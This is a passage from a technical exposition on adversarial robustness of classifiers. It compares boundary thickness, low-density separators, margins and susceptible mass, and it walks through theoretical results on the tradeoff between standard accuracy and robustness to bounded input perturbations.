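Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure that also uses the classifier's confidence. Let g be the predicted probability of one class minus that of another, so that g = 0 where the two are tied. Take a pair of inputs x and x′ to which the classifier gives these two labels, and follow the straight segment between them. The boundary thickness is the average, over many pairs, of

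‖x − x′‖₂ × (the share of the segment on which α < g < β),

where α and β are chosen levels between −1 and 1. In the main experiments, x was a random training image and x′ was an adversarial version of it, made by an ℓ2 attack towards a randomly chosen class. With α = 0 and β = 0.75, the thickness is the distance over which the original class's lead shrinks from 75 percentage points to a tie.

The minimum margin is a special case. To obtain it, set α = 0 and β = 1, take x′ to be the nearest boundary point, and use the smallest length in place of the average. In general, though, thickness depends on more than the position of the boundary. For a logistic classifier with weights w, and segments long enough to span both levels, the thickness at α = 0 and β = 0.75 is

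ln 7 / ‖w‖₂, or about 1.95 / ‖w‖₂.

Multiplying all the weights and the constant term by ten leaves every label and every margin unchanged, but makes the classifier more confident and divides the thickness by ten. An attacker who only wants to change the label has the same chance of success.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that thickness was a useful indicator for real networks. They adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 many times, varying one aspect of the training at a time, such as the learning rate or when they stopped. Networks with thicker boundaries tended to have higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The average margin, which they approximated along the direction of an attack, did not distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones. The minimum margin was close to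 zero in every network because some images lay extremely close to the boundary.

This is a correlation among similar networks, and a thicker boundary can still be easy to cross. Yang and colleagues also measured networks trained with mixup, which uses blends of two images. Mixup gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training and better accuracy on images with noise, blur or simulated weather. But a ResNet-18 trained with mixup classified 96 per cent of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly and only 2 per cent when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 256 levels.

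### When the least dense hyperplane has the widest margin

The belief that the widest margin lies in the sparsest region is correct in one precise sense, which Pavlidis and colleagues proved. They define the density on a hyperplane as the integral of ρ over it, which is the density-weighted boundary area of a flat boundary. Since ρ is unknown, they estimate it by placing a small bell curve on each of the n data points. The width h of these curves is the bandwidth. If the i-th point lies at distance mᵢ from the hyperplane, the estimated density on the hyperplane is

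(1 / (n h √(2π))) × Σ exp( −mᵢ² / 2h² ).

Minimising this expression without restrictions would move the hyperplane far outside the data, where the density is almost zero and all points get the same label. Pavlidis and colleagues therefore require the hyperplane to stay within a chosen number of standard deviations of the data's mean, measured perpendicular to the hyperplane.

The bandwidth h determines how the formula weighs many distant points against one close point. Suppose one candidate line has a hundred points at distance 0.2, a second has a single point at distance 0.1, and all other points are far from both. With h = 0.1, the sums are 13.5 for the first line and 0.61 for the second, so the second has the lower density. With h = 0.03, the sums are about 0.00000002 and 0.004, so the first has the lower density. If the bell curve is narrow enough, the nearest point outweighs any fixed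 number of points farther away.

For a fixed dataset, the minimum-density hyperplane converges to the maximum-margin hyperplane as the bandwidth h shrinks to zero, provided the maximum-margin hyperplane is unique. This theorem concerns the estimated density, not the true density. A good density estimate needs a bandwidth wide enough to average over many points. As h → 0 with the data held fixed, every accidental gap in the sample becomes a region of low density in the estimate.

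Pavlidis and colleagues illustrate this with points from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters. They removed a few points to create a narrow empty strip running in a different direction from the true minimum-density line. At a large bandwidth, their method found approximately the true line. As they reduced the bandwidth, the line turned towards the empty strip until it was indistinguishable from the maximum-margin line.

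*Learning Low-Density Separators* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2009) studies whether the widest-margin hyperplane approaches the lowest-density one as the sample grows. It calls a method consistent if its answer converges to the true minimum-density hyperplane whenever there is a unique one. In one dimension, choosing the midpoint of the widest gap between neighbouring points is consistent. Among m points drawn uniformly at random from an interval of length 1, the widest gap is about ln(m)/m, or 0.007 for 1,000 points. Where the density is half as high, the widest gaps are nearly twice as wide, so in a large sample the widest gap overall lies close to the point of lowest density.

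Ben-David and colleagues had no corresponding proof for two or more dimensions and listed the question as open. Pavlidis and colleagues describe the widest-margin method as consistent only in one dimension, but the original paper does not prove that it fails in higher dimensions.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that a different method, restricted to hyperplanes through the origin, is consistent in any number of dimensions. The method counts the data points within distance γ of each hyperplane and picks the hyperplane with the fewest. As the sample size m grows, γ has to shrink, but more slowly than 1/√m, so that the strip around each hyperplane still holds enough points for a reliable count. The share of points in the strip estimates the susceptible mass at radius γ under ℓ2. If γ were instead fixed at the attack radius, the method would look for the hyperplane with the least data within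 the attacker's reach.

No sample size is large enough to locate the low-density region of every distribution, even in one dimension. The density may be constant except for a notch so narrow that the sample contains no point in or near it, and then no method can locate the notch. Whether the boundary lies in such a notch makes little difference to an attacker with a fixed ε, because moving the boundary there removes very little data from the strip of half-width ε around the boundary.

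### Where the notions disagree

The weakness of density as a criterion is clearest when an empty gap separates the classes. Suppose wheat measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and rye measurements from 2 to 3, and the classes are equally common. Any threshold between 1 and 2 classifies everything correctly. The table compares a threshold just above 1 with one at 1.5.

| | Threshold at 1.01 | Threshold at 1.5 |
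|---|---|---|
| Density at the threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Average margin | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Minimum margin | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Susceptible mass at ε = 0.2 | 9.5% | 0% |

With the threshold at 1.01, the attacker can reach all the wheat above 0.81, which is 19 per cent of the wheat and 9.5 per cent of the data. Density does not distinguish the two positions. Neither does the average margin, because moving the threshold away from the wheat moves it the same distance closer to the rye. Only the minimum margin ranks the two positions correctly here, but in the example with the vertical and tilted lines it ranks the wrong boundary higher at ε = 2.

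Density can also be a misleading guide to robustness when there is no gap, because a short crossing of a dense region can be more robust than a long path through a sparse one. Suppose one boundary crosses a 1 mm wide bridge of data where ρ is 0.25 per square millimetre, and another with the same standard risk goes around the bridge along a 20 mm path where ρ is 0.025. Their density-weighted areas are 0.25 and 0.5. For an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.05 mm, the susceptible mass is about 2.5 per cent for the short crossing and 5 per cent for the long path. The short crossing is more robust even though it runs through data ten times as dense and violates the cluster assumption.

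Some low-density methods would select the long path. Graph-based methods link nearby data points and look for a boundary that cuts few links. *Asymptotic Justification of Bandlimited Interpolation of Graph signals for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2015) explains that, with suitable scaling, the total weight of the cut links approaches a weighted volume of the boundary as the number of data points grows. Each link needs a data point at both ends, so the number of links near the boundary grows with the square of the density, ρ². Bousquet and colleagues also found ρ² in the limit of a closely related graph penalty. With this weighting, the short crossing scores 0.0625 and the long path 0.0125, so the graph criterion selects the long path, even though it has twice the susceptible mass.

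A low total puts some limit on the highest density along a flat boundary. Pavlidis and colleagues proved that the estimated density at any point of a hyperplane is at most the estimated integral times (2πh²)^((1−d)/2), where d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, with h = 0.1, this factor is about 4. With the same h and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it has more than 1,800 digits, so the bound puts no useful limit on the density at a single point on the boundary.

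Finally, density depends on the coordinates. In the earlier example with class centres at −2 and +2, the density in the original units is 0.054 at 0 and 0.200 at 2, so 0 is the sparser place for a threshold. Replacing each measurement with its percentile in the whole dataset spreads the values evenly between 0 and 100. No region is then sparser than any other, even though the underlying data, the labels and the set of possible classifiers are unchanged.

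The difference between the two thresholds depends on the norm that limits the attacker's changes. If the attacker can change the original measurement by 0.1, the susceptible mass is 1.1 per cent for a threshold at 0 and 4.0 per cent for a threshold at 2. In percentiles, the same attack moves an input by about half a point near 0 and by two points near the centre of a class. Converting the data to percentiles therefore leaves the susceptible mass unchanged, as long as the attacker's permitted changes are converted too. If the attacker could instead shift every input by the same number of percentile points, the threshold at 0 would have no advantage.

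Even a change of units can alter the ranking of boundaries. In a square with evenly distributed data, a vertical and a horizontal line through the centre have the same density-weighted area. Stretching the horizontal axis tenfold reduces the density to a tenth everywhere. The vertical line keeps its length, so its density-weighted area also falls to a tenth, but the horizontal line becomes ten times as long, so its value does not change. The new ranking is correct for an attacker whose budget applies to the stretched coordinates, but not for one whose budget applies to the original ones. The density-based distances of Bousquet and colleagues can mislead in a similar way, because a sparse gap can look wide even if an attacker needs only a small change to cross it.

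### The data within the attacker's reach

For an attack with radius ε, the relevant number is the height of the curve B_r at r = ε, with distances measured in the attacker's norm. Under ℓ2, the density-weighted boundary area is half the curve's slope at r = 0, so it predicts the height at ε only if the curve is nearly straight up to that radius. The minimum margin is the radius at which the curve first rises above zero. The average margin gives an area that depends on the curve at all radii, including those larger than ε. Two classifiers can have the same value for any one of these summaries and still differ widely in the height of the curve at ε.

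Zhang, Peng and Yang proved their inequality without assuming anything about the density, so it also covers empty gaps and data that lie on a thin surface. They also describe a learning algorithm by Lange and Vasilyan (2025) for a certain family of bell-shaped distributions. It finds a classifier whose standard risk is close to that of the best linear classifier and whose susceptible mass, the mass near the boundary, grows at most roughly in proportion to the attack radius.

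Susceptible mass is also easier to estimate than density in a space of thousands of dimensions. For one fixed classifier, the estimate is the share of fresh test inputs with a margin of at most ε. With 10,000 inputs, its standard error is at most half a percentage point, whatever the number of dimensions. Searching for the best boundary is harder because the estimate has to be accurate for every candidate at once. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, with m inputs, the error for hyperplanes in d dimensions is at most √((d + ln(1/δ))/m) with probability 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, this bound is about 2 percentage points for 10,000 seeds in the plane, but 25 points for 50,000 images with 3,072 values each.

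For a neural network, the remaining difficulty is deciding whether a given margin is below ε. A successful attack proves that it is, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it isn't, so the share of test inputs with successful attacks is a lower bound on the share that are susceptible. Given a guaranteed lower bound on each margin, the share of test inputs whose bound is below ε is an upper bound on the susceptible share.

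## How the most accurate boundary can be fragile

The Bayes boundary is where the two class-weighted densities are equal, regardless of how much data lies there. If we take the two bell curves with means −1 and +1 and discard 90% of the inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, whatever their class, the ratio of the two densities stays the same at every point, so the Bayes threshold stays at 0. But the density ρ at the threshold drops from 0.242 to 0.031, and an attack with ε = 0.1 adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk instead of 2.5.

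When a lot of data lies near the Bayes boundary, another boundary may be more robust and almost as accurate. The two classes are almost equally dense there, so moving the boundary slightly corrects nearly as many errors as it causes. The same small move can noticeably change how many points an attacker can push across the boundary.

### Two Gaussian classes in the plane

Goibert and Dohmatob's remark about low-density boundaries is based on a two-dimensional example with two equally common classes. The two features average 1 and 0.25 in class 1, and −1 and −0.25 in class 0. Within each class, they are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5.

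Let μⱼ be the mean of feature j in class 1 and σⱼ its standard deviation. The log ratio of the two class densities is 2 Σ μⱼxⱼ/σⱼ², so the Bayes classifier is linear and gives feature j the weight μⱼ/σⱼ². Here the weights 1/1² and 0.25/0.5² both equal 1, so the Bayes boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.

An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.2 can move each feature by up to 0.2, which is a fifth of the first feature's mean but four fifths of the second's. The attack would reduce the accuracy of a classifier that used only the first feature from 84.1 to 78.8 per cent, and that of one that used only the second from 69.1 to 54.0 per cent. The Bayes classifier weights each feature by how informative it is before the attack, so under attack it relies too heavily on the second.

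The best weights under attack follow from a formula for robust accuracy. For an input of class 1, the score w·x is normally distributed with mean w·μ and variance Σ wⱼ²σⱼ², and the attacker can lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Class 0 is the mirror image. The robust accuracy is therefore

Φ( (w·μ − ε Σ|wⱼ|) / √(Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²) ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Because Φ always increases, the task is to make the fraction as large as possible.

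- Each weight should have the same sign as its feature's mean, since the opposite sign lowers the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. The numerator then equals Σ |wⱼ|(|μⱼ| − ε).
- If |μⱼ| is at most ε, the feature cannot add anything to the numerator, so its weight should be zero.
- For the remaining features, write mⱼ = |μⱼ| − ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ |wⱼ|mⱼ is at most √(Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²) × √(Σ mⱼ²/σⱼ²), and the two sides are equal when |wⱼ| is proportional to mⱼ/σⱼ².

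The most robust linear classifier therefore has weights

wⱼ ∝ sign(μⱼ) × max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0) / σⱼ².

This is Goibert and Dohmatob's Lemma 1, which is the Bayes formula with every mean moved towards zero by ε. In the example, ε = 0.2 gives weights of 0.8/1 = 0.8 and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, which define the same line as (4, 1). Goibert and Dohmatob drew the lines with weights (1, 1) and (4, 1) over a density plot of the data without giving an attack radius.

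| | Bayes line (1, 1) | Robust line (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 86.8% | 85.4% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy lost to the attack | 9.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Density integrated along the line | 0.270 | 0.234 |
| Distance from which the attacker can reach the line | 0.283 | 0.243 |

The robust line gives up 1.4 points of standard accuracy and gains slightly less than that in robust accuracy.

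Lower density along the (4, 1) line accounts for about half of its predicted advantage over the Bayes line, although Goibert and Dohmatob attributed the advantage to density. The density is 13 per cent lower along the (4, 1) line, and the strip of inputs from which an ℓ∞ attacker can reach the line is 14 per cent narrower. An ℓ∞ attacker can move inputs furthest towards a diagonal line, because equal changes to both features move them straight towards it. Multiplying density by distance gives a predicted loss of 7.6 points for the Bayes line and 5.7 for the (4, 1) line.

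Measuring the attack in ℓ2 isolates the effect of density because the strip is then equally wide around both lines. An attack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.2 lowers the accuracy of the Bayes line by 6.2 points and that of the (4, 1) line, which runs through sparser data, by 5.2. This one-point advantage is smaller than the (4, 1) line's 1.4-point deficit in standard accuracy, so the Bayes line has the higher robust accuracy against this attacker, at 80.6 per cent compared with 80.2.

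Lemma 1 compares only linear classifiers, so it leaves open whether a curved boundary could do better under the ℓ∞ attack. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates a theorem that rules this out. The original proof, in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), covers any two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. It uses an attacker who shifts every input of a class by the same amount. In the example, this attacker subtracts 0.2 from both features of every class 1 input and adds 0.2 to both features of every class 0 input. The shifted classes are still normal, with means ±(0.8, 0.05), and no classifier can be more accurate on them than their own Bayes classifier, which has weights (0.8, 0.2) and an accuracy of 79.0 per cent. The (4, 1) line has the same accuracy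 against the strongest attack, so no boundary of any shape can do better against that attack.

The formulas in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) show that the two optimal boundaries can coincide for Gaussian data, for example when the classes are equally common, the noise is the same in every direction and the attack is in ℓ2. When the boundaries differ, more data does not remove the conflict. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one family of Gaussian problems, a model trained against attacks has a strictly higher standard error than the Bayes classifier even with unlimited training data, except in one special case.

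### Stripes as narrow as the attack radius

Zhang, Yu and colleagues constructed an example in which the Bayes classifier loses all of its accuracy under attack. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class alternates in stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier follows every stripe and has a standard risk of 0. But every input lies within ε of a stripe of the other class, so the classifier's robust risk is 1. A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, has standard and robust risks of one half, because it mislabels half of the inputs and no attack can change its output.

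No classifier has a lower robust risk than this. We can pair each class 0 input with the class 1 input exactly ε to its right. The attacker can move one onto the other, and any label the classifier gives that position is wrong for one of them. Every classifier therefore has a robust risk of at least one half.

The density ρ is 1 everywhere, so the example has no sparse region for a boundary to pass through. With ε = 0.1, the Bayes boundary consists of nine points and has a density-weighted area of 9. A classifier can reduce that area only by removing boundary points, which means mislabelling whole stripes. This is worthwhile when the stripes are narrow. For stripes of width s, the Bayes classifier is vulnerable on about 2ε/s of the inputs, those within ε of an edge. Under attack, it beats the constant classifier only when the stripes are more than four attack radii wide.

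Zhang, Peng and Yang turned the same choice into a general lower bound, which they call the "erase-or-retain" mechanism. Real classes usually mix near a boundary instead of switching abruptly. Suppose the majority class changes briefly over a stretch of width h and the classes' shares depart from one half by about h^β there, where a larger β means a more gradual change. A classifier that ignores the stretch, and so erases it, adds about h × h^β to the standard risk. A classifier that follows the stretch has boundary points around it and pays about ε in susceptible mass. Whichever it does, the cost is at least of the order of

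min(h^(β+1), ε).

The Bayes classifier keeps every stretch, however narrow. With β = 1, erasing a stretch of width h adds about h² to the standard error, so erasing stretches narrower than about √ε improves robust accuracy. For ε = 0.01, that means widths of up to about 0.1, or ten times the attack radius, ignoring constants.

Zhang, Peng and Yang ran a simulation with a single feature whose majority class reverses in two narrow islands, each about 0.1 wide. Their formula implies that erasing one island lowers standard accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and erasing the other lowers it by 3.2. They fitted many classifiers to 3,000 examples and, for each limit on excess standard risk between 2 and 10 points, picked the classifier within that limit that had the lowest robust risk. As the limit rose, the robust risk barely changed at first, then fell, then levelled off. This would be expected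 if robustness improves only once the limit is high enough to let the classifier erase an island.

They also proved that the conflict can affect how fast a method learns. For some classes of distributions and some attack radii, a method whose standard risk falls as fast as possible in the worst case as the number of examples n grows cannot also achieve the best rate for robust risk. In their example, the excess robust risk falls as n^(−3/8) when standard risk is unconstrained, but only as n^(−1/3) when the method must also achieve the best rate for standard risk. Both go to zero, and the ratio between them grows as n^(1/24), so doubling the ratio takes about 17 million times as many examples. This conflict is much milder than the one in the striped example, where ε matches the width of the stripes exactly.

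### Many weak features

Adding features to the Gaussian example makes the Bayes classifier more accurate but more fragile. Goibert and Dohmatob's construction extends to any number of features. With ten, the standard deviations fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.1, and each mean is the square of the corresponding standard deviation, so the Bayes weights are again equal. An attack of size ε = 0.2 lowers the Bayes classifier's accuracy from 97.5 to 82.7 per cent. The classifier from Lemma 1 gives zero weight to the four features with means below 0.2, and its accuracy drops from 96.6 to 90.1 per cent. Compared with the Bayes classifier, it loses less than one point of standard accuracy and gains more than seven points under attack, a much better trade-off than with two features.

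Dan and colleagues compare two classification problems that both have a Bayes error of about one in a billion. All features have a standard deviation of 1. In the first problem, one feature has class means of ±6 and the others carry no information. In the second, each of the d features has class means of ±6/√d. If an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 6/√d, which is 0.1 for 3,600 features, the lowest possible robust risk in the first problem is still only about two in a billion. In the second it is one half, because the attacker can move both class means to zero and make the classes indistinguishable.

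The density along the Bayes boundary is the same in both problems, about 0.000000006, so both boundaries lie where there is almost no data. But an attacker limited to an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can move an input only 0.1 towards the boundary when there is a single strong feature, compared with 0.1 × √3,600 = 6 when there are 3,600 weak ones, which is the whole distance from the class mean to the boundary.

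*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) combines strong and weak features in one problem, so that a classifier has to choose between them. The labels are +1 and −1, equally common. The first feature equals the label with probability p, for instance 95 per cent, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is on the order of 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, one weak feature alone predicts the label 51.2 per cent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise and gives an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the first feature.

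An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The weak features then have the same distribution as the other class's, and the accuracy of a classifier that averages them drops to 0.1 per cent. The first feature is almost unaffected, because reversing its sign would take a change of more than 1.

The Bayes classifier uses all the features, but the weak ones together usually outweigh the first. Its standard accuracy is about 99.95 per cent, and it too fails almost completely under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this happens to every accurate classifier. If the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the robust accuracy is at most

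δ × p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent standard accuracy has at most 76 per cent robust accuracy.

The factor of 19 comes from two groups of inputs that no classifier can tell apart. Consider an input with label +1 whose first feature is correct. The attack leaves the first feature pointing to +1 but makes the weak features point to −1. The input then looks the same as an unattacked input with label −1 and a misleading first feature, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Inputs with a correct first feature make up 95 per cent of the data and those with a misleading one make up 5 per cent, so each percentage point of standard error on the misleading inputs can add up to 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets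 all the misleading inputs wrong and has a standard and robust accuracy of 95 per cent.

The training objective determines which of these solutions a learner finds. For slightly stronger weak features, with η at least 4/√d, Tsipras and colleagues prove that minimising the ordinary loss of a support vector machine gives a standard accuracy above 99 per cent and a robust accuracy below 1 per cent. Minimising the loss under attack gives a standard and robust accuracy of p. They saw the same pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were weakly correlated with the label, whereas the robust one gave them none. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its standard accuracy but lowered its robustness.

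One objection is that an accurate and robust classifier for photographs must exist, because people recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes. The theorem allows for this, because a classifier could be both accurate and robust by relying on the first feature if that feature were always right. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if such a classifier exists, ordinary training may not find it.

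Another reply is that the conflict comes from the set of available classifiers. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, cite Nakkiran's proposal that robust classification conflicts with simplicity, and that a rigid family of classifiers causes the loss of accuracy. They describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but the theorem covers every classifier, so a more flexible one would not help in that example. The pairing argument for the stripes also applies to every classifier.

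Morris and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits the conflict for a fixed distribution with continuous densities. It assumes that the difference between the class-weighted densities grows steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary. Within any bounded region, the robust-optimal classifier's boundary then differs from the Bayes boundary by a distance of at most order √ε, or order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. The constants depend on the distribution, so the theorem does not contradict the striped example, where the stripes become narrower as ε shrinks. The theorem does not apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because the first feature takes only two values and has no density.

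### When a few quantities determine many features

An image carries far fewer independent pieces of evidence than it has pixels. Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, but estimates suggest they lie near a surface of about 14 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, the estimate is about 35. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, argue that this kind of low-dimensional structure can reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

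In their model, k hidden quantities z determine all d features of an input x. In the simplest version, x = Wz, where W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, and z follows a normal distribution around +μ or −μ, depending on the class. The Bayes classifier recovers z from x and then classifies z, so an attack on x matters only if it shifts the recovered z. An ℓ2 change of size ε shifts it by at most ε/s, where s is the smallest nonzero singular value of W, the factor by which W stretches the hidden direction it stretches least. If s grows without limit as features are added, the shift approaches zero, and the Bayes classifier's robust risk approaches its standard risk. That standard risk is the lowest possible, and no classifier's robust risk can be below it, so the Bayes classifier becomes nearly optimal for robust risk too.

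Javanmard and Mehrabi give a case where every row of W has length 1 and W stretches all hidden directions equally, so s = √(d/k). With the estimated dimensions for CIFAR-10, √(3,072/35) is about 9.4, so an ℓ2 attack on the pixels would move the hidden quantities by only about a ninth of the attack's size. Every feature measures the same few quantities, so the attacker has to alter all the features consistently. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, every weak feature has its own independent noise, and the classifier becomes accurate only by pooling signals that are each smaller than ε.

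The protection is much weaker against an ℓ∞ attacker. For attacks in the ℓp norm, with p at least 2, the theorem requires

ε × d^(1/2 − 1/p) / s → 0.

Under ℓ∞ the exponent is ½, and with s = √(d/k) the left side becomes ε√k, so the number of features cancels out. Suppose one hidden quantity has mean ±1 and variance 1, and every pixel equals either that quantity or its negative. Changing every pixel by 0.1 shifts the recovered quantity by 0.1, however many pixels there are, and the risk rises by the same 2.5 percentage points as in the one-dimensional example with two bell curves. The reply therefore doesn't remove the conflict for the ℓ∞ attacks in the Gaussian example or in that of Tsipras and colleagues.

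To test the idea on images with a known Bayes classifier, Javanmard and Mehrabi used a method by Richardson and Weiss to fit mixtures of Gaussians to handwritten 0s and 6s. They generated new images from the mixtures and computed the Bayes classifier from the fitted densities. They then attacked one image of a 6 at each of three hidden dimensions. The Bayes classifier first failed at an ℓ2 change of 22.6 when the hidden dimension was 1, at 11 when it was 10, and at 7 when it was 100. The order agrees with the theory, but the sizes are probably too large because Javanmard and Mehrabi computed the attacks against a separate neural network. An attack aimed at the Bayes classifier itself might have succeeded with a smaller change. A change of 22.6 is also close to the maximum of 28, which would turn an entirely black image white. In a test on 1,000 images with ε = 12, the accuracy lost to the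 attack fell towards zero as the hidden dimension decreased.

A classifier can be vulnerable even when the data are low-dimensional. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that a classifier that uses only one feature remains vulnerable however many features there are, because the attacker has to change only that one. A linear classifier can also be vulnerable because of weights that don't affect its scores on unaltered inputs. Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂ then give every unaltered input the same label, so they have the same standard risk. But at the point (1, 0), the ℓ2 margin is 1 for the first score and 0.32 for the second, because the second score's boundary tilts towards the data. For the linear version of their model, Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that training a linear classifier under attack avoids this problem without knowledge of W, provided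 the condition on s holds.

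## How the best boundary moves as the attacker grows stronger

When the attack radius ε is zero, the robust-optimal classifier is the Bayes classifier. As ε grows, the robust-optimal boundary usually moves away from the Bayes boundary. García Trillos and Murray worked out the direction and speed of this movement, first in one dimension and then in higher dimensions.

### The best threshold for one measurement

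Suppose a classifier predicts class 1 to the left of a threshold b and class 0 to the right. An attacker can cause an error on every class 1 input above b − ε and on every class 0 input below b + ε. Moving the threshold a tiny distance δ to the right protects the class 1 inputs just above b − ε, which have probability w₁ρ₁(b − ε)δ. It also exposes the class 0 inputs just above b + ε, which have probability w₀ρ₀(b + ε)δ. At the best threshold these two amounts are equal, so

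w₁ρ₁(b − ε) = w₀ρ₀(b + ε).

At ε = 0, this is the condition for the Bayes boundary. At larger ε, it compares the classes at two different points, the farthest on each side of the threshold from which the attacker can still reach it.

The condition holds at every small ε, so both sides must change at the same rate as ε grows. Writing b′ for the speed of the threshold, db/dε, and ρ′ for the slope of a density, this means

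w₁ρ₁′(b − ε)(b′ − 1) = w₀ρ₀′(b + ε)(b′ + 1).

Solving for b′ at ε = 0 gives

b′ = −ρ′(b) / D, where D = w₀ρ₀′(b) − w₁ρ₁′(b).

D is positive because class 0 overtakes class 1 at b. The threshold therefore moves at first toward lower data density ρ, which is consistent with the low-density claim.

García Trillos and Murray illustrate this with two equally common classes. Class 1 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class 0 is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Class 0 is more likely in both tails because it is more spread out, so the Bayes classifier predicts class 1 only between two boundary points.

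| | Left boundary | Right boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Position at ε = 0 | −2.571 | 1.238 |
| Density ρ at that position | 0.015 | 0.185 |
| Initial speed b′ | −2.60 | 0.73 |
| Position at ε = 0.1 | −2.833 | 1.313 |

Both boundary points move outwards, away from the bulk of the data. The left one moves more than three times as fast, although it starts in a region less than a tenth as dense. The two weighted densities have similar slopes around the left point, so D is small and the boundary can move a long way without much loss of accuracy.

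### The cost and benefit of a small move

A small move away from the Bayes boundary reduces accuracy only slightly. The difference between the two weighted densities is zero at the Bayes boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it, at rate D, so a move of δ raises the standard risk by about ½Dδ².

For a small ε, the attack adds about ερ(b) to the risk. Moving the boundary a distance δ toward lower density reduces this by ε|ρ′(b)|δ and reduces the susceptible mass by twice as much. The move also raises the risk without an attack, but that increase is proportional to δ², so for a small enough δ the reduction is larger. Some movement therefore lowers the risk under attack whenever the density slopes at the Bayes boundary. The net reduction is largest at δ = ε|ρ′(b)|/D, which agrees with the speed formula.

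At that distance the net benefit is ½ε²ρ′(b)²/D, which is proportional to the square of the attack radius. In the example with ε = 0.1, moving both boundary points to their best positions raises the standard risk from 22.67 to 22.73 per cent and lowers the robust risk from 24.74 to 24.67 per cent. The attack adds about two percentage points to the Bayes classifier's risk, and the best possible boundary reduces that increase by only 0.07 percentage points.

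### Larger radii and uniqueness

The balance condition only guarantees that a tiny shift of the threshold brings no first-order improvement. García Trillos and Murray proved that, for small enough ε, starting at the Bayes boundary and moving it according to the speed formula gives the best classifier of any kind. The theorem requires smooth densities that cross at finitely many points, and their slopes must differ from each other at each crossing.

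As in the striped example, the proof pairs class 0 inputs with class 1 inputs at most 2ε away, so the attacker can move both inputs in a pair to the point halfway between them. The robust risk is at least half the probability of the paired inputs, and García Trillos and Murray construct a pairing for which this bound equals the risk of their boundary.

Their formula does not cover boundary points that appear or vanish as ε grows. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, covers every radius in one dimension. Frank proved that when the data has a density, at least one robust-optimal classifier has only regions wider than 2ε. Its boundary points satisfy the balance condition wherever the densities are continuous. One can therefore find the best classifier by listing the points that satisfy the condition, using them as the endpoints of regions wider than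 2ε, and comparing the robust risks of the resulting classifiers.

One of Frank's examples shows how a region disappears. Class 0 makes up 10 per cent of the data and has density 1/5 between −0.25 and 0.25. Class 1 has density 3/5 on both sides, out to −1 and 1. The Bayes boundary points are at ±0.25 and the standard risk is zero, but an attacker with ε = 0.05 can cause errors on 8 per cent of the inputs. The best boundary points against this attacker are at ±0.20, a distance ε inside the sparser class. The attacker can then no longer cause errors on class 1 inputs, so the robust risk falls to 4 per cent, while the standard risk rises to 2 per cent.

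By ε = 0.125, the best boundary points have moved to ±0.125, and the attacker can cause every class 0 input to be misclassified. Predicting class 1 everywhere is then equally robust, since both classifiers have a robust risk of 10 per cent. However, its standard risk is 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the classifier with two boundary points. Choosing the most accurate of several equally robust classifiers can therefore reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

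Frank calls two robust-optimal classifiers equivalent if relabelling any part of the region where they disagree leaves the robust risk unchanged. The robust-optimal classifier counts as unique if all robust-optimal classifiers are equivalent. Uniqueness matters because training usually minimises a convex loss instead of the number of errors. Frank reports a later result that, for data with a density, minimising such a loss under attack is guaranteed to lead to the lowest robust risk exactly when the robust-optimal classifier is unique. In Frank's examples with classes of unequal size, uniqueness often failed at only a few values of ε.

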